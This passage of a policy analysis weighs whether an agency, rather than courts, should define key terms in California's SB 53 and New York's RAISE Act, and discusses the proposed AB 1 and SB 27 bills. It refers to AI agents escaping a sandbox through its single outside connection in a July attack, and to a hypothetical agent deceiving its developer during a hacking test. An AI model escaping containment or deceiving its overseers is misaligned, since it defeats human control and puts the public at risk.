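Courts can settle what SB 53 and the RAISE Act mean, but only after somebody sues, and usually one term at a time. An agency with the power to write regulations could answer many of the same questions in advance. DIGIT will have that power in New York from January, while California lawmakers removed a narrower version from SB 53 before passing it. On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would change who decides what the terms mean there.

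### Making frameworks comparable

One argument for letting an agency define these terms comes from SB 53's findings. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. The Act requires reporting but does little to standardize it.

In the example of the two developers, one restricts a model once it solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and the other once it solves 90. Outsiders can tell that the first developer is more cautious only because both use the same tasks. If the second developer wrote its own set of 40 tasks and put its threshold at 30, outsiders could not tell which developer would restrict a model first.

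An agency could require every large developer to publish its results on a shared set of tests and still let each developer choose its own threshold. The frameworks would then be comparable without being equally strict. The agency would have to replace the tests regularly, since developers might start training their models to pass them.

Standard forms would not show whether the answers were true. The advocacy group ARI objects that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An agency that could define terms but not inspect anything would not solve that problem.

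### Warning developers before penalizing them

Companies also have an interest in clear definitions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, criticized an order on state purchases of AI that Governor Newsom signed in March 2026. The order used terms such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy" without defining them, and it set no threshold for compliance. The order is separate from SB 53, and R Street was not asking for a stronger regulator. But a developer could make the same complaint about "foreseeable and material risk" in SB 53, where a violation could bring a $1 million penalty.

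The Hugging Face attack suggests the complaint has some merit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of one of the new bills, that it is "unclear" whether the attack, or any other incident in the past year, met SB 53's reporting threshold. She chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, and if she cannot tell, a developer can fairly claim that it could not tell either.

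A regulation written in January 2026 might not have helped, because few officials would have foreseen such an attack. An agency could at least have clarified the law for the next incident.

The European Commission has done this for the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report "serious incidents". The Act's definition of that term was designed for AI systems rather than the models underneath them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* concludes that the Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside the definition, partly because "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission recognized the mismatch in its guidelines on AI models, which carry weight because of its role in that part of the law. LawAI calls the Commission's solution a "workaround". Guidelines leave more doubt than an amendment would, but Cal OES could not safely publish even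 guidelines, because a general interpretation of SB 53 would probably be an underground regulation.

### Keeping definitions up to date

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the legal definition of "frontier" should change as the technology does. A definition that is too broad burdens relatively harmless models, and one that is too narrow misses dangerous models.

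This is a good argument for updating, but New York's arrangement only partly allows it. DIGIT can revise its definition of "material" at any time, subject to notice and comment, but it cannot change the threshold of 10^26 operations, which is the part most likely to become outdated.

California lawmakers expected to update the law themselves. They found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislation can be slow. A California bill passed in the autumn of 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, almost 18 months after the Hugging Face attack, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately. Lawmakers may move sooner, however. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports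 that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on AI safety legislation when he takes office in January.

Agencies are not always faster than legislatures. DFS took 29 months to turn its advice on reporting ransomware into a regulation. An agency's ability to deal with small questions that would never justify a bill is probably a bigger advantage than its speed.

### Would regulations freeze immature practice?

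Opponents of detailed rules worry that officials would write today's methods into law before anyone knows whether they work. In an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey favors starting with mandatory transparency instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly described SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies could fill in as they established best practices.

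The July attack illustrates the danger. Suppose an agency had issued a regulation in early 2026 deciding that a sandbox with one outside connection, like OpenAI's, was secure enough. The agents escaped through that connection, but the design would still have counted as secure enough until the agency amended the regulation.

The objection is much weaker for definitions. Whether 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries should be counted together as 55 casualties does not depend on how engineers build sandboxes, and a new model will not make the answer obsolete. An agency could therefore define a "single incident" or "serious injury" without choosing anyone's safety methods. "Material risk" falls in between, because a useful definition would have to explain how to estimate risk. An agency could have such a definition expire after two years unless officials renewed it.

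Carnegie's later report on implementing SB 53 (November 2026) takes a middle position. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. They support a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

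Their summary says California needs better capacity to evaluate models and a response to **recursive self-improvement**, which means AI systems fully automating the research that produces their successors. It does not prescribe a level of detail for frameworks or a new threshold. They also accept that some implementation questions will stay unresolved. That leaves room for guidance from a public body, though their approach depends more on the state's ability to check facts than on its power to define terms.

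### Do officials know enough?

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. An office that knows less than the companies it regulates might write an unworkable definition or copy one from a developer's framework.

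This is a serious problem for an office as new as DIGIT. But if no agency defines a term, a judge will have to decide what it means, and the judge probably knows even less about AI and will hear mainly from experts hired by the two sides. Inexperienced officials can at least consult publicly and correct a mistake without waiting for another lawsuit.

Some questions also need little technical knowledge. A lawyer with no background in AI could decide how to count money that banks recover after a fraud. It would be reasonable to let an agency start with these questions and leave the harder technical definitions until it has more staff.

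### Would the companies capture the regulator?

Even a well-staffed agency might come to see the law as the companies do. Few people understand frontier AI, and they move between government, research and industry. The Carnegie report discloses such moves by three people who worked on it: Michael Chen to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of its writing group to Anthropic, and Dean Ball of its advisory group to OpenAI. The report states that all three finished their work on it before moving, and nothing in these disclosures suggests that a future employer influenced the text.

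An agency official who drafted a definition of "loss of control" could later take a job at a company that benefits from it. A waiting period before such moves would reduce the risk, but it might also make it harder for the agency to recruit qualified staff.

Companies can also influence legislators, as Winshell's account of SB 53 suggests. Under the current law, developers can shape much of a framework's meaning without influencing anyone, because they write it. Rulemaking would make some of their influence more visible, since companies would have to submit comments and the agency would have to answer the main ones.

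Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects some critics to use the capture argument against the new California bills too, claiming that the bills favor the leading companies. He replies that the significant restrictions would apply only to frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is a good answer about which companies the bills would burden, but it does not rule out later pressure on the office that administers them.

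### Did lawmakers want to leave this to developers?

SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, as staff told the California Assembly, and supporters saw this as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called SB 53 a better first step than the vetoed SB 1047 because SB 53 left room for experimentation while giving the state information about emerging risks. It also said the law's value would depend on how the state carried it out.

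A stronger regulator might also have lost SB 53 the votes it needed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed to gain support, while more modest ones that reflected existing industry practice became law.

These points explain California's choice in 2025, but they do not show that it was right for 2026. New York's legislature has since given an office rulemaking power while leaving most safety methods to developers, so lawmakers can do both. Newsom's position has changed too. He signed SB 53, which leaves companies to write their own safety frameworks, and ARI notes that he once said it "does a little, not enough". In November he accused President Trump of allowing "the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving AI regulation to the companies, according to the governor's office.

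### Private verifiers or state standards?

California considered giving private organizations a large role in interpretation. Newsom's September order asked officials to study a system in which outside experts would verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. An independent verification organization would decide whether the standards for these checks were "adequate".

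Such an organization would have some of the influence of a regulator without being one. If two developers both wrote that they "may" consult outside experts, one organization could accept that wording and another could reject it. The state would need a way to resolve the difference.

A version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. In the version Newsom signed, the Government Operations Agency only sets the criteria for verification organizations.

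The recommendations that Newsom released in November would give the state a larger role. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. The advisers included the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

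### AB 1: evaluators and emergency orders

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would amend SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Her summary and Mowshowitz's analysis describe these changes:

| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
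| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES may issue them |

AB 1 would settle some questions in the statute itself. It would widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include the loss-of-control incidents of last summer, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. But its new definitions would raise other questions, such as how to count the pay of researchers who work only partly on frontier models. For example, a developer might spend $80 million on training frontier models and $30 million on researchers who devote half their time to smaller ones. If all the researchers' pay counted, the total would be $110 million and the developer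 would pass the new threshold. If only half counted, the total would be $95 million and it would not.

The embedded evaluators would judge whether a developer was complying with the law. Like the auditors that lawmakers dropped from SB 53, they could have spotted the disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework before the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, but their opinion would not bind a court.

Cal OES would gain a more direct power, because it could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. It would first have to decide whether an incident qualified. Suppose an AI agent deceived its developer during a test of the agent's hacking skills, and Cal OES ordered the company to shut the model down. The company might argue that the deception fell within the exemption for evaluations, but it would have to challenge the order in court, where a judge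 would probably interpret the exemption independently under *Yamaha*. Cal OES's reading would still have immediate consequences for the company, which none of its readings has today.

Bauer-Kahan's summary does not describe a general power for Cal OES to write regulations. Unless the final bill adds one, other developers could not safely treat an order to one company as a rule that applies to them. Cal OES would be able to stop a model in an emergency but not to define "material modification" for all developers.

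AB 1 would probably not settle whether OpenAI should have reported the July attack. In *McClung v. Employment Development Department* (2004), the California Supreme Court explained that courts interpret existing laws, although they may consider a later legislature's view. Bauer-Kahan describes the bill as expanding the reporting duty, which suggests that the new definition would apply only to later incidents. OpenAI might cite her description as evidence that the old duty was unclear.

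### SB 27: limits that officials can move

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would delegate more to the government. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of a developer's computing power that may go to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also limit how quickly capabilities advance. The government would decide how these limits change over time.

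This goes well beyond explaining what a statute means, because an official who lowered a cap from 30% to 20% would change what developers may do. Becker told reporters that the state has to be able to "throttle" recursive self-improvement, as quoted in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

The definition of AI research would matter as much as the size of the cap. Suppose the cap is 25% and a developer with 100,000 chips uses 20,000 for AI research and another 10,000 to run models that help its engineers write training software. The developer complies if only the first group counts as research, but exceeds the cap by 5 percentage points if both do. Someone would have to decide quickly, because the company could shift thousands of chips from one use to the other in the time it takes to file a lawsuit. The case for an agency interpreter is therefore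 stronger under SB 27 than under SB 53.

Mowshowitz reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and the California Department of Justice are co-sponsoring both bills. If the bills pass, Bonta's successors will have more specific duties to enforce and less reason to rely on the Unfair Competition Law for conduct that SB 53 may not cover.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would give regulators more authority, but another general rulemaking power would add little because DIGIT can already define most of the current Act's terms. A second law would make more difference if it let DIGIT set safety standards or penalize a developer for a poor framework. DIGIT does not clearly have either power now.

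Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, which, like California's and New York's, combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards. Each state will have to decide for itself which standards are equivalent. One state might accept a federal rule that another rejects, even if their statutes used the same words, because no state's officials or courts can bind those of another.

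Federal legislation could reduce or remove the states' role if it overrides their laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute response to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, argues that a federal law should override state laws because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. DIGIT's regulations would then lose their force wherever the federal law applied, and federal judges would make the final decisions about what that law's terms mean. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's proposals as a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave state interpreters in place. A federal incident-reporting standard of that kind might also give Cal OES its first occasion to use its only rulemaking power under SB 53. Any new federal law may take some time because it would have to survive a possible veto from a president who favors light regulation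 (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).
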